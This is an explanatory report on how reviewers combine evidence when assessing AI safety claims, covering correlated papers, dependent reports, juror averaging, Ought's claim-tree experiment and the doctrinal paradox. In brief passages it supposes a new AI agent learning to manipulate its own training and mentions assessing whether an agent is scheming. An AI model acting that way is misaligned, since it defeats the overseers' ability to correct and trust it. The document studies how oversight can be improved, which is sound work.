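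The mistake is in the multiplication. If the system is unsafe and the assumption holds, ten "safe" reports require ten separate errors, with a probability of 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. If the system is unsafe and the assumption fails, the ten reports are as likely as they would be for a safe system, with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The joint likelihood ratio is therefore

0.9¹⁰ / (0.8 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.2 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 5.

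Even odds become 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. The system has a 1 in 6 chance of being unsafe, about 340 times the chance the reviewer calculated.

| Papers reporting "safe" | Ratios multiplied | Correct joint ratio | Probability of "safe" from multiplying | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 68% | 68% |
| 2 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 82% | 78% |
| 3 | 9.8 | 4.4 | 91% | 81% |
| 5 | 45 | 4.9 | 98% | 83% |
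| 10 | about 2,000 | 5.0 | 99.95% | 83% |

The second and third papers are useful because they guard against mistakes that only the first might contain. By the fifth, if the system is unsafe, it is almost certainly because the assumption has failed, and more papers of the same kind cannot detect that. For n papers the joint ratio is 1 / (0.8 × (1/3)ⁿ + 0.2). The first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the 0.2 stays, so the ratio cannot exceed 1/0.2, or 5.

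Once there are ten such papers, it is better to look for independent evidence or investigate the assumption than to add another paper of the same kind. An eleventh paper with the same ratio of 2.1 that doesn't depend on the assumption, or on anything else the others share, would raise the joint ratio to about 10.7 and the probability to 91%. Investigating the assumption could raise the probability further. If it raised the assumption's own probability from 0.8 to 0.99, the existing ten papers would support a probability of 99%.

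The ratio has an exact ceiling only if the papers are worthless when the assumption fails. A method may keep some of its value even if the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose that when the assumption fails, each paper reports "safe" on an unsafe system with a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. The ratio then has no ceiling and keeps growing slowly as papers accumulate, but ten papers still give a joint ratio of only 16, or a probability of 94%.

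### When more agreement should lower confidence

In the ten-paper case, additional agreement eventually stops helping. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that it can also do harm. Its example is a police line-up in which each witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time, figures based on experiments. There is a 1% chance that the police have run the line-up badly, for instance by placing the suspect beside people who look nothing like the culprit. If so, each witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty.

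On these figures, if guilt starts at even odds, its probability peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and is below 60% with ten. In a fair line-up, ten witnesses would all pick out a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, so their unanimity suggests the line-up was biased. Agreement among the ten papers doesn't produce this decline, because a safe system yields "safe" reports just as readily as a failed assumption does.

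A statistics blog post, also called *Too good to be true*, describes most of the conclusions as reasonable but a bit exaggerated. Its author doubts that the chance of the witnesses being right could fall to that of a random guess, and suspects the model assumes independence. The fall does depend on the strong assumption that witnesses at a biased line-up are no use at all. In an example about testing Roman pottery, Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that if the tests keep a little accuracy after a hidden failure, confidence first drops and then climbs back towards certainty. Even then, a reviewer who sees more agreement than fallible methods should produce has reason to look for a common cause.

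### Where the shared errors come from

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated uncertainty to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. AI agents share weights, training data and training methods. For example, agents trained against the same *reward model*, which scores their outputs, all inherit its biases. Human reviewers share systematic biases, so several of them can pass the same mistake. The research process adds shared assumptions, methods and concepts, as in the ten papers.

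They expect the first source to make AI research more correlated than human research. Their paper makes an argument about a future research programme and does not measure this, but the experiments with judges give it some support. On three datasets, Kohli found an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI panel. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because the correct answer was defined as the one most annotators gave. Grading short answers is also much simpler than research.

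Some of these links are easy to find, such as two papers that use the same technique to examine a model's internals. Others are hard to find because a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent. Suppose that three statements each have a probability of 0.5 and that any two are both true with a probability of 0.25, as if they were independent. All three can still never be true together. This happens if there are four equally likely situations, one in which all three statements are false and three in which exactly two are true, with a different pair each time. A reviewer who tested every pair for correlation would find none and would give the whole a probability of 0.125, when it is zero.

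The links can also change suddenly. Some papers may rely on the new agent being unable to manipulate its own training. If it learns to do so, those papers all fail at once, even if they had seemed unrelated.

An average can also hide such patterns. Hossain and colleagues compared mistakes that most judges share with mistakes concentrated in a smaller group. In the second case, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They conclude that a single correlation figure isn't enough to choose a voting method, and recommend testing the methods on a small set of examples with trusted answers.

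### Why existing oversight methods don't solve this

Bowkis and colleagues argue that methods such as debate and amplification don't yet work for safety assessments, because they have no satisfactory way to combine parts that are probabilistic and correlated. Debate breaks a claim into a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the steps are true. But in a safety assessment, each subtask yields a probability, such as the chance that a model will answer a certain type of question honestly, given the results of one experiment. To combine these probabilities, someone has to work out how they depend on one another.

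In the invented example, ten correct likelihood ratios of 2.1 are compatible with a joint ratio of 2,000 if the papers are independent and with 5 if they share the assumption. Checking the individual ratios, however carefully, can't show which joint ratio is right. In a debate, the opposing AI could object that all ten papers rest on one theory, but the judge would still have to estimate how likely the theory is to fail and how much evidence the papers would provide if it did.

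Summaries make the problem worse because they can hide whether sources overlap. Pilditch and colleagues describe a person who wants to know whether a storm is coming and hears only from Danny, who has spoken to Alex and Jessie. If Alex and Jessie read the same weather report, their agreement is worth less than if they read different ones. The person can't tell from Danny's message which it was, and Danny may not know either. Pilditch and colleagues show that a standard probability model can't be used to calculate how much to discount the message, because the person building the model has to supply that discount as an input. A reviewer at the top of a claim tree is in a similar position if she receives only the verdicts on the sub-claims.

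Using fewer papers would leave fewer links to understand, but if an agent selects the most important papers, the reviewer has to trust its selection, as Bowkis and colleagues point out. They suggest that an agent could instead periodically write a few new papers that capture what a large collection has established. A second agent would try to predict the original collection's conclusions from the new papers alone, and its success would measure how much the new papers had preserved. People would then have less to check, but if ten papers share a mistaken assumption, a condensed version could pass the test and still contain that assumption. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing directly whether AI agents can make accurate predictions about sets of correlated events.

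One reader of the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on the forum LessWrong expects overconfidence to be the smaller problem. People know that AI-written research contains mistakes, the reader argues, so they will give each paper less weight, and millions of AI-written papers might change their minds no more than thousands of human-written ones would. The main problem would then be weak evidence and slow progress. This is a plausible prediction of how people will behave, but discounting each paper separately is a poor substitute for finding the shared assumption. If a reviewer halves the weight of each of the ten papers by taking the square root of its likelihood ratio, the combined ratio is still about 45. That gives a probability of about 98%, which is well above the correct 83% and would keep rising with more papers.

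The other reader compared the problem to the pricing of complex mortgage investments before the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts estimated how closely defaults were correlated, but their data came from a period when house prices had only risen. Each model was correct for that period, and all of them failed when prices fell. In this reader's view, better ways to combine the evidence would probably not have helped, because nobody involved had an incentive to question the framework. Any formula for dependence has a serious limit, because a reviewer of real research may not know which assumption the papers share or how likely it is to fail. The ceiling of 5 was calculated with both known.

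### When dependence makes evidence stronger

A link between two sources can also make their reports support a conclusion more strongly. Pilditch, Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove in *Dependencies in evidential reports* that this can happen when only some of the reports have arrived or when the reports contradict each other.

*Integrating dependent evidence* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2018) gives an example in which two experts, Bailey and Campbell, investigate whether sabotage caused a plane crash. The initial probability of sabotage is 50%, and each expert working alone is wrong 20% of the time. In one version Bailey never sees Campbell's report, and in the other she reads it before writing her own. Reading Campbell's report lowers Bailey's error rate to 10% if Campbell is right and raises it to 40% if Campbell is wrong.

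| Reports received | Probability of sabotage if Bailey worked alone | Probability if she read Campbell's report |
|---|---|---|
| Bailey: sabotage (Campbell's not yet received) | 80% | 84% |
| Bailey: sabotage; Campbell: no sabotage | 50% | 60% |
| Both: sabotage | 94% | 90% |

When only Bailey's report has arrived, it is more reliable if she has read Campbell's, because it then draws on the work of both experts. Campbell is right 80% of the time. After reading Campbell's report, Bailey is wrong 10% of the time when Campbell is right and 40% of the time when Campbell is wrong, so her overall error rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 40% = 16%, compared with 20% when she works alone.

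When two independent reports of equal quality disagree, they cancel out. But if Bailey has read Campbell's report and still reaches the opposite conclusion, her disagreement is informative, because she would contradict a correct report only 10% of the time and a mistaken one 60% of the time. Campbell is right 80% of the time, so the odds are 0.2 × 0.6 to 0.8 × 0.1, or 3 to 2, in favour of Bailey's conclusion. When the two experts agree, Bailey's report adds less support than an independent one would, since she may simply have followed Campbell.

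With these figures, both advantages exist only if reading Campbell's report reduces Bailey's overall error rate below 20%. If she merely copies Campbell, her error rate is 20% and there is no advantage. If a mistaken report misleads her more than a correct one helps, the advantages become disadvantages. Pilditch and colleagues chose the halving and doubling for illustration and say that how to set these rates is an open question. They also asked 200 people to estimate the rates. The median answers, 15% and 36%, would give an overall error rate of 19.2%, so the benefit would be very small.

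For AI oversight, this is a reason not to separate all reviewers by default. If a reviewer knows that a capable colleague has approved a step and rejects it anyway, her objection may deserve more weight than one made without knowing the first verdict. The result doesn't help with the ten papers, because they all agree.

Repeating a test with the same device can have a similar benefit. Pilditch and colleagues describe work by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann on whether this is better than using a different device. Agreement between different devices normally supports a conclusion more strongly. But if it is unclear whether a device works at all, consistent results suggest that it isn't producing random noise, which can make repetition the better choice. Consistency is evidence only against random faults, because a device that always reports "safe" would also be consistent.

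## How do people combine the parts they have judged?

People who have judged the parts of a case separately usually average them, even when the average bears little relation to the probability of the whole. *Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024) reports four experiments on how mock jurors get from the elements of a civil claim to a verdict. This matters for AI oversight because a review scheme may specify carefully how people check each part but leave someone to combine the judgments in their head.

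### Averaging instead of multiplying

In the first experiment, 766 people read about Bill, who bought a house from Steve and then discovered a plumbing problem that would cost $15,000 to repair. Steve had described the plumbing as excellent. To win, Bill had to prove either two or four elements of fraud, such as that Steve knew the statement was false. Stronger evidence raised participants' average estimate of the probability that Bill had proved his case from 53% to 82%, so they were paying attention to the evidence. But the average estimate was about the same with two elements (66%) as with four (68%), and about three quarters of participants found for Bill either way. If the elements were independent and each had a probability of 80%, the probability that all of them were true would be 64% with two elements and 41% with four.

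Participants might have thought that the elements overlapped so much that two more elements added little doubt. The third experiment removed this possibility by telling people that the elements were independent and explaining what that meant. Irvine gave 251 people 12 versions of the case, stated the probability of each of two elements, and compared each person's answers with several simple rules. With elements at 60% and 70%, for example, multiplying gives 42% and averaging gives 65%. Irvine counted people as following none of the rules if their answers were, on average, more than 10 percentage points away from the results of every rule.

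The fourth experiment, with 399 participants, used phrases such as "somewhat likely" instead of numbers. One group of 124 people turned each phrase into a number before judging the whole case.

| Rule closest to a person's answers | Third experiment, no tutorial beforehand | Third experiment, tutorial first | Fourth experiment, group giving numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the elements | 56% | 55% | 60% |
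| Multiply the elements | 4% | 12% | 5% |
| Use the lower element | 5% | 11% | 13% |
| Use the higher, the first or the second element | 12% | 9% | 10% |
| No consistent rule | 23% | 13% | 11% |

The tutorial was a page explaining probability, with a short quiz that included a question on the chance of getting two particular results in a row from coin flips. It tripled the share of people who multiplied and made answers less erratic, but it didn't change the verdicts. In four of the 12 cases, each element's probability was above 50% but their product was below 50%. Of those who saw the tutorial first, 66% found for the plaintiff in all four cases, compared with 69% of the others. The right verdict in such cases is debatable because of the conjunction paradox, but the right probability is still the product, since Irvine had said that the elements were independent. Everyone in the fourth experiment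 also saw the tutorial first, and few of them multiplied.

Averaging can also hide a failed element. If one element has a probability of 40% and the other 90%, the average is 65%, but the probability that both hold cannot exceed 40%. In the third experiment, people's verdicts agreed with their own overall probability in about 11 of the 12 cases, but agreed with the rule that both elements must pass in only about nine.

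Extra material can also easily mislead a reviewer who averages the steps' probabilities. Suppose an AI's argument depends on one step that is 40% likely to be true, and its report adds nine more necessary steps that are each 95% likely. The average rises from 40% to almost 90%, but if the steps are independent, the probability that all ten are true falls to about 25%.

Irvine's second experiment tested whether the wording of legal instructions matters. Some of its 93 participants were told to find for Bill if every element was more probable than not. The others read an instruction that left them free to find against him even then. In the first group 57% found for Bill, and in the second 54% did. This is weak evidence that the wording has no effect. Irvine notes that the sample was too small to rule out a small effect, and only five participants gave probabilities that were each above 50%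 but whose product was not.

Irvine summarises two older studies that suggest the same thing. In 1978 Goldsmith asked Norwegian law students how likely it was that a cigarette lighter found in a stolen car belonged to the defendant, that the defendant had left it there, and that both were true. They rated the chance that both were true higher than the figure Goldsmith calculated from their separate estimates. Some students averaged the two probabilities, while others leaned towards the higher or the lower one. The test is imperfect because the defendant is more likely to have left the lighter there if it was his, which would justify an estimate above the product of the two probabilities. In 1990 Wiggins and Breckler used a six-hour mock civil trial to compare general verdict forms with special ones, which ask jurors about each element. The special forms led to higher damages but did not change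 how often the plaintiff won, so they did not make the jurors stricter.

People commit the *conjunction fallacy* when they rate two statements together as more probable than one of them alone. Legal training doesn't prevent this error. Cevolani and Crupi (2022) discuss documented cases in judicial reasoning.

### Noticing dependence without allowing for it

People often recognise that one report depends on another but still give it nearly full weight. Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024), in *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, gave 80 people two stories, one about a patient who might have a tumour and one about a suspect who might be guilty. In each story, the initial probability of the tumour or of guilt was 10%, and two experts then reported that the tumour was present or the suspect guilty. One expert was a novice, right 80% of the time, and the other was a senior, right 95%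 of the time. The second expert had read the first expert's report in only one of the stories.

On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the second report's dependence on the first at 46 when the second expert had read the first report and 11 when he had not. But their final probabilities were similar, at 84% when he had read it and 87% when he had not, and the difference was not statistically significant. For independent experts, the stated error rates give 89%, so participants were about right when the second expert had not read the first report. If he had merely copied it, the correct figure would be 68% with the senior reporting first and 31% with the novice first. Participants weren't told how much the second expert relied on the first report, but they answered almost as if he had not relied on it at all. Those who rated the dependence higher raised their estimates less after the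 second report, although this explained only about 4% of the variation.

Xie and Hayes (2022, *Sensitivity to Evidential Dependencies in Judgments Under Uncertainty*) asked participants to work out which of two urns some balls came from, using the testimony of several informants. Some informants relied only on what they had seen, and others also considered what earlier informants had said. In two experiments, participants generally gave both kinds of testimony similar weight. In a third, participants who believed that independent evidence was worth more gave it more weight, but Xie and Hayes conclude that only a minority of people behave this way.

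*Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, by Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch, combined three forms of dependence in one experiment with 465 participants. An investigator named Eric reports that a warehouse fire was arson. Two other investigators also write reports, Robert after reading Eric's and Jimmy without reading it. The experiment also varied whether Robert and Jimmy worked for Eric's company, whether they examined the same evidence as Eric, and whether they agreed with him. Most participants said they would rather see Jimmy's report. This preference disappeared only when Robert and Jimmy both came from other companies and examined other evidence. In that case, more people considered the two reports equally valuable. But participants did not change their beliefs more after reading Jimmy's report than after reading Robert's. The design may have contributed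 to this, because everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having seen Robert's when judging Jimmy's.

Studies differ on whether people take account of independence between sources. Strittmatter and colleagues cite studies in which people valued opinions more if the informants had no access to each other's views. In the plane-crash experiments by Pilditch and colleagues, people recognised the advantage of independence when two equally reliable investigators agreed, but largely ignored dependence when one investigator was more reliable than the other. Reviewers of AI work will usually be in the second situation, because the logs, tests and expert opinions they combine are not equally reliable.

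People also seem more likely to allow for dependence between parts when they judge less at once. Schum and Martin found in 1982 that people counted redundant evidence twice when they summed up a whole case in one number, but were sensitive to the redundancy when they made more detailed estimates.

### Judging the whole case at once

Reading everything and forming a single overall judgement, instead of combining separate ones, also has a problem, because people adjust their assessment of the evidence to fit the verdict they are forming. They give more weight to items that support it, discount items that conflict with it, and read ambiguous items in its favour. This makes the verdict seem more certain, which encourages further adjustment. Psychologists call the result a *coherence shift*. Simon, Snow and Read demonstrated it in 2004 by giving mock jurors new DNA evidence after the jurors had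 leaned towards a verdict. Jurors who changed their minds about the verdict also changed their assessment of other evidence logically unrelated to the DNA.

An experiment at the University of Erfurt measured how much this process affects confidence. Ninety-eight students read about Hans, one of eight people with access to a company safe from which €5,200 had disappeared. A technician said he saw Hans leave the office where the safe was, and two minutes later a camera recorded a car of the same rare kind as his. Another witness saw Hans at a school function so soon afterwards that he would have had little time to get there. The next day he repaid a loan of €4,870 with money he said came from his sister-in-law. Sixty-one students found Hans guilty and 37 acquitted him.

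The students then judged the items one at a time. For example, they estimated how likely the technician was to say he saw Hans leave if Hans had left, and if Hans had not. The experimenter entered each student's answers into a Bayesian network and calculated the probability of guilt they implied.

| Average probability of guilt | Students who convicted | Students who acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate before judging the items | 80.4% | 45.0% |
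| Own estimate after judging the items | 75.7% | 45.1% |
| Calculated from their answers | 69.0% | 62.8% |
| Calculated, leaving out the missing witness | 50.5% | 40.5% |

The two groups mostly agreed on the strength of each item, so their disagreement about guilt arose mainly when they combined the items. Judging the items one at a time barely changed their overall estimates, and the two groups came close to each other only when the network combined the items for them. If people check every part of an AI's claim and then give an overall impression, that impression may be as inflated as if they had not checked the parts.

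However, agreement doesn't establish accuracy, and we can't tell from the story whether Hans took the money. The calculated probabilities also varied more from student to student than the students' own estimates did, because many students answered some questions with 0% or 100%. Because of this variation, the real gap between the two groups' calculated averages could be as large as about 20 points, still well below the original 35. The experimenter also had to exclude another 16 students whose answers could not be reconciled with the evidence.

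The calculation also depended heavily on how the experimenter drew the network. The last two rows of the table differ only in whether it counts against Hans that he did not call his sister-in-law as a witness. Counting it changed the result by about 20 points, far more than the remaining gap between the groups. The legally correct choice was to leave it out, because the prosecution could have called her too.

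### Which steps to take out of people's heads

People in these experiments were reasonably good at judging how strong a single item was and at noticing that one report depended on another, but they were bad at working out what those judgments implied together. Reviewers of an AI's claim should therefore write down the probability that each step is correct, assuming the earlier ones are, and then multiply the probabilities. When two reports share a source, reviewers should estimate how often the second would repeat a mistake in the first and calculate how much it adds, rather than discount it by feel.

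People also need to compare their result with the standard of proof explicitly. In the Erfurt experiment, students stated the probability of guilt they thought a conviction required. Of the 61 who convicted Hans, 50 had given a probability of guilt below their own threshold. A review team can avoid this by setting the threshold before anyone sees the result and then comparing the result with it.

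Asking people for numbers may itself make their answers more consistent. In Irvine's fourth experiment, one group gave a probability for each element, another answered yes or no on each, and a third judged only the whole case. At the end, everyone stated what number they attached to each verbal phrase. Using those numbers, Irvine could find no consistent rule behind the answers of 42% of the first group, 72% of the second and 57% of the third. The yes-or-no group was the least consistent, and its questions were the most similar to the pass-or-fail verdicts in many AI reviews.

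A formula cannot correct for a dependence missing from the reviewers' numbers. Strittmatter and colleagues also built a Bayesian network for each participant from that person's own estimates of how the first expert's report would affect the second. These networks did not distinguish between dependent and independent experts either, because participants described a similar influence in both cases. The questions may have caused this, because it is odd to ask how one expert's mistake affects another who never saw it. Even so, someone who knows where the evidence came from has to decide which items are connected before reviewers supply numbers.

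### A checklist for judges

Hampson's *Combatting Bayesian Criticism* (2026) offers judges a checklist of eleven questions that require no numbers. Judges can use it alone or in discussion to test a conclusion they have already begun to form. They start by identifying the main hypothesis and its alternatives, and consider which seemed more probable before the evidence. Then, for each item of evidence, they consider whether they would expect to see it if the hypothesis were false.

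The checklist is based on twelve errors that Dahlman (2024) lists in *A Systematic Account of Probabilistic Fallacies in Legal Fact-Finding*. Dahlman read hundreds of Swedish cases, in which judges explain how they assessed the evidence, and found many examples of such errors, but did not measure how common they are.

Question 10 of the checklist concerns *dependence neglect* (treating dependent evidence as independent). It asks whether any items depend on one another, what connects them and how that might affect their value. Question 11 concerns *link-skipping* (ignoring a step between the evidence and the conclusion). In Hampson's example, investigators find fibres from the defendant's blue hoodie at the scene of a burglary. The fibres suggest that the hoodie was there, but somebody else may have been wearing it. Question 11 asks what assumptions connect the evidence to the hypothesis,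 how well supported they are, and whether each step has another explanation.

In the invented hospital report, question 10 should reveal the shared server log, and question 11 should reveal the assumption that the update changed the files.

Hampson has not yet tested the checklist but plans experiments on whether it helps people recognise errors and avoid making them. Avoiding errors is the harder test, because participants in Strittmatter and colleagues' study recognised dependence and still gave the second report almost full weight. Judges may also skip any question they think they have already considered, so a judge who reached the wrong answer earlier can skip the question and keep the error. Because the checklist avoids numbers, it also leaves out the multiplication of independent evidence, which is on Dahlman's list. None of its eleven questions covers how likely it is that all the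 steps of an argument hold together, so a reviewer could answer every question carefully and still average the probabilities of the steps.

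## What happens when each reviewer sees only one step?

A review scheme can give each person a single step and combine their judgments with a fixed rule. This keeps reviewers from averaging the parts in their heads, as Irvine's mock jurors did, but it also means that nobody sees how the parts fit together. Ought's 2020 experiment on film reviews, an early test of this arrangement with human judges, had mixed results.

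### The film-review experiment

The critic Roger Ebert wrote the reviews. The expert who wrote each root claim was at least 90% sure whether it was true or false, and built a claim tree to support it even if they thought it was false. A different expert added rebuttals, which had to be short quotations from the review. The judges never read the review, only their own step and its rebuttals.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones, using 2,722 judgments. Each tree came in three versions. At depth 0, judges saw only the root claim, and at depth 1 they also saw quotations. At depth 2, the tree also had sub-claims, which made about four steps per tree. Judges' median estimate at depth 0 was 50% for both true and false claims, which showed that they couldn't guess the answers from the root claim alone.

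Several people judged each step, so Ought needed two settings to turn their estimates into a verdict. The *percentile* determines which estimate counts. The 50th percentile is the middle estimate, and the 1st is practically the lowest. The *threshold* is the probability that this estimate must exceed for the step to pass. Ought then combined the steps by the weakest-link rule.

In the table, *precision* is the share of accepted claims that were true, *recall* is the share of true claims that the method accepted, and *accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that were right.

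| Estimate that counts (depth 2) | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile | 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| 1st percentile | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th percentile | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

With the best settings, the method accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only one of the 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the data, and someone reviewing an AI's report has to choose them before knowing the answer. The sensible-looking settings in the bottom row do little better than rejecting every claim (0.51). Settings tuned to these 49 trees would probably do worse on another 49. The sample is also small, so the accuracy of 0.69 has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. Depth 1 reached 0.65 with its own best settings, so the experiment doesn't show that adding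 sub-claims helped.

The settings matter so much because judges of the same step disagreed widely. Judges also tended to believe what they read, and for most steps the average estimate was above 50% even when the claim was false. Under the best settings, almost none of the judgments affect the result. Each depth-2 tree received about 32 judgments, and a single judge who put one step below 23% could get the whole claim rejected. This caught false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

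These disagreements were about short quotations from film reviews. Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a step in an AI safety assessment, which is to judge how relevant an experiment on a specially built test model is to whether the next AI agent is scheming. There is little reason to expect closer agreement on that.

Ought hoped that deeper trees with smaller steps would do better, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, a review with more checks catches more false claims and is also more likely to reject a true one. If steps pass independently, a recall of 0.42 over about four steps means each step of a true claim passes roughly 81% of the time. At that rate, a true claim with 20 steps would pass less than 2% of the time. To keep recall at 0.42, each of the 20 steps would have to pass about 96% of the time, so the smaller steps would need to be much easier to judge.

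### What the judge of one step can't see

Ought examined the errors made with the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, when nine false claims passed and 12 true ones failed.

One of the false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and the film "a movie about slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and mentions elsewhere in the review that one of them is a college graduate. Ought estimates that in cases like this, the quotation alone makes the claim more than 60% likely, while the whole review makes it less than 10% likely. A judge who sees only the quotation and answers 60% has made no mistake. The expert who wrote the rebuttals knew the claim was false, but could quote only 200 characters of the review. Sometimes 300 would have been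 enough, but in other cases the evidence against the claim was spread across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Adding judges doesn't help with this kind of error, because they are all missing the same text. If each judge has a 40% chance of getting such a step right, a majority of 11 judges gets it right only about 25% of the time, even if their mistakes are independent.

Missing evidence was a bigger problem. One root claim was that the reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements and its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. None of these shows that the reviewer was pleased because of the political statement, and the reviewer was in fact excited about the film's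 artistic treatment of history. The judges of the last step saw all four sub-claims but overlooked the gap. The other expert couldn't point it out, because no quotation from a review can show what the review leaves out. Of the nine false claims that passed, Ought lists overlooked gaps as a cause in eight and overly complex steps as a cause in eight.

True claims failed for a related reason. In six of the 12 cases, the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect for a small tree. One review includes a paragraph describing how a decent woman named Ruth suffers one indignity after another. The paragraph as a whole is favourable, but no single sentence in it reveals much about whether the film is good, so a judge who sees one short quotation has almost no evidence. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and trees also contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

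Ought proposed letting opponents make their own claims in rebuttals instead of only quoting. An opponent could then write that nothing in the review places the activists in high school. This seems the most promising of Ought's suggestions, but the experiment didn't test it. Ought's judges lost context they needed, though withholding context can be useful. Forensic laboratories sometimes do it to prevent bias.

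The experiment can't show how much the splitting reduced accuracy, because no group of judges read a whole tree or a whole review for comparison. The "correct" answers came from the experts, who were Ought employees familiar with the aims of the study. Whoever wrote a claim also wrote its tree.

### Has anyone made the comparison since?

No human experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared reviewers who each see one step with reviewers who see the whole argument. The closest experiments divide the material but let every reviewer see all of it.

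In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to each check ten AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten solutions contained a planted error. Each student saw the solutions in one of four formats.

| Format | Right about whether the solution was correct | Found the faulty step |
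|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% |
| One step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% |
| Lines of code | 82.5% | 80.1% |
| Diagram linking the steps | 85.6% | 85.2% |

The second column is the better measure, because a student who marked every solution as wrong would have scored 90% in the first. All three new formats beat plain text. The diagram did best, which would fit the idea that reviewers need to see how steps connect, but the differences among the new formats were not statistically significant. The new formats also added a summary of the problem and colour-coded the numbers, so the division into steps may not explain the improvement. Students could also go back to earlier steps, which Ought's judges could not.

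Two smaller studies also favour working with parts when the reviewer can see the whole. In *Evalet*, by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), ten practitioners checked an AI model's evaluations of other AI-written texts. The practitioners found 48% more faulty or inconsistent evaluations when the model rated individual fragments than when it gave each text an overall score. In *FactReview* (2026), ten graduate students reviewed research papers, with 36 reviews in each condition. They found 9.4 known issues per paper in 25 minutes with an AI tool that extracts and checks a paper's claims, 7.1 in 34 minutes with a general AI assistant, and 5.6 in 96 minutes unaided. This comparison measures the value of the AI's help more than that of splitting a paper into claims.

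*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) directly compares AI judges that assess an answer piece by piece with ones that assess it as a whole. Four models judged how well a reference text supported each answer. On one set of questions, all four were more accurate when judging the whole answer, by 7 to 16 percentage points. The advantage came mainly from answers with only partial support. On another set the result was reversed, so neither method is better in general.

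### When majorities accept every part but not the whole

Giving reviewers better context would not solve every problem with voting on parts. Suppose three reviewers, Ana, Ben and Carla, have all read the whole invented hospital report and its evidence. They agree that the report's argument holds exactly when A (the outage began after the update) and B (the update changed the component that failed) are both true. Ben thinks a backup job changed the files, so he rejects B. Carla has found a nurse's complaint that predates the update, so she rejects A.

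| Reviewer | A | B | Argument holds (A and B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the three vote on each part separately, A and B both pass and the report is accepted. If they vote on the whole argument, it fails two to one. Ben and Carla each have an objection that would defeat the report, but when the vote is on the parts, the other two outvote each of them.

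Lawyers call this the *doctrinal paradox*. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, take their main example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant breached it. A majority answers yes to each question, but only one judge answers yes to both and so finds the defendant liable. List and Pettit also imagine three employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Two of them think the danger is serious, two think the measure would work and two think the loss is bearable, but none accepts all three points, so voting on each point separately would approve a sacrifice that all three employees oppose.

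Philosophers call this problem the *discursive dilemma*. In *The doctrinal paradox, the discursive dilemma, and logical aggregation theory*, Mongin (2012) insists that it is different from the doctrinal paradox, which is a conflict between two ways of reaching a verdict, voting on the parts or voting on the conclusion. The discursive dilemma is broader. A group that votes on every statement can end up with contradictory opinions, even though each member is consistent.

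### Giving different parts to different people

Under a scheme like Ought's, nobody would notice the conflict in the table, because nobody votes on the whole argument after seeing all of it. The verdict could also depend on who checks what. If one of the three reviewers checks A and another checks B, there are six ways to assign them, and the report passes in three. For example, it passes if Ben checks A and Carla checks B, although both of them think it is wrong.

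A vote on the whole claim can also be less accurate than votes on its parts. List, in *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), considers a claim that is true exactly when all its premises are true. Suppose there are two premises, and each reviewer is right about each one 60% of the time, with all errors independent. When the claim is true, a reviewer recognises both premises as true only 36% of the time, so a large group voting on the claim will almost certainly reject it. If the group votes on the premises instead, the majority will almost certainly be right about both. A large group's vote on the whole claim is reliable only if reviewers are right about each premise more than 71% of the time.

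In what List calls a *distributed premise-based procedure*, different people vote on different premises. Each premise then gets fewer votes, but the voters may know more about it. With 50 people and two premises, specialists who are right more than 64% of the time do better than generalists who are right 60% of the time. With 52 people and four premises, specialists would need to be right more than 91% of the time to do better than generalists who are right 75% of the time. List considers the required improvement small in typical cases, but it grows with the number of premises.

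These results depend on reviewers being right more often than not about each part, and on their errors being independent. Ought's high-school example meets neither condition, because the quotations suggest the wrong conclusion and every judge sees the same ones. List's specialists gain knowledge by focusing on one premise, whereas the judges in Ought's example had less information than someone who had read the review.

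### What the impossibility theorem proves

List and Pettit proved that changing the voting threshold cannot remove the dilemma. They place three conditions on a voting procedure:

- It works for any combination of opinions, as long as each person's own opinions are consistent.
- It gives everyone's opinions equal weight.
- It decides every statement by the same rule, looking only at the votes on that statement.

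No procedure that meets all three conditions can guarantee a complete and consistent set of group opinions when the statements include A, B, "A and B" and the negation of "A and B".

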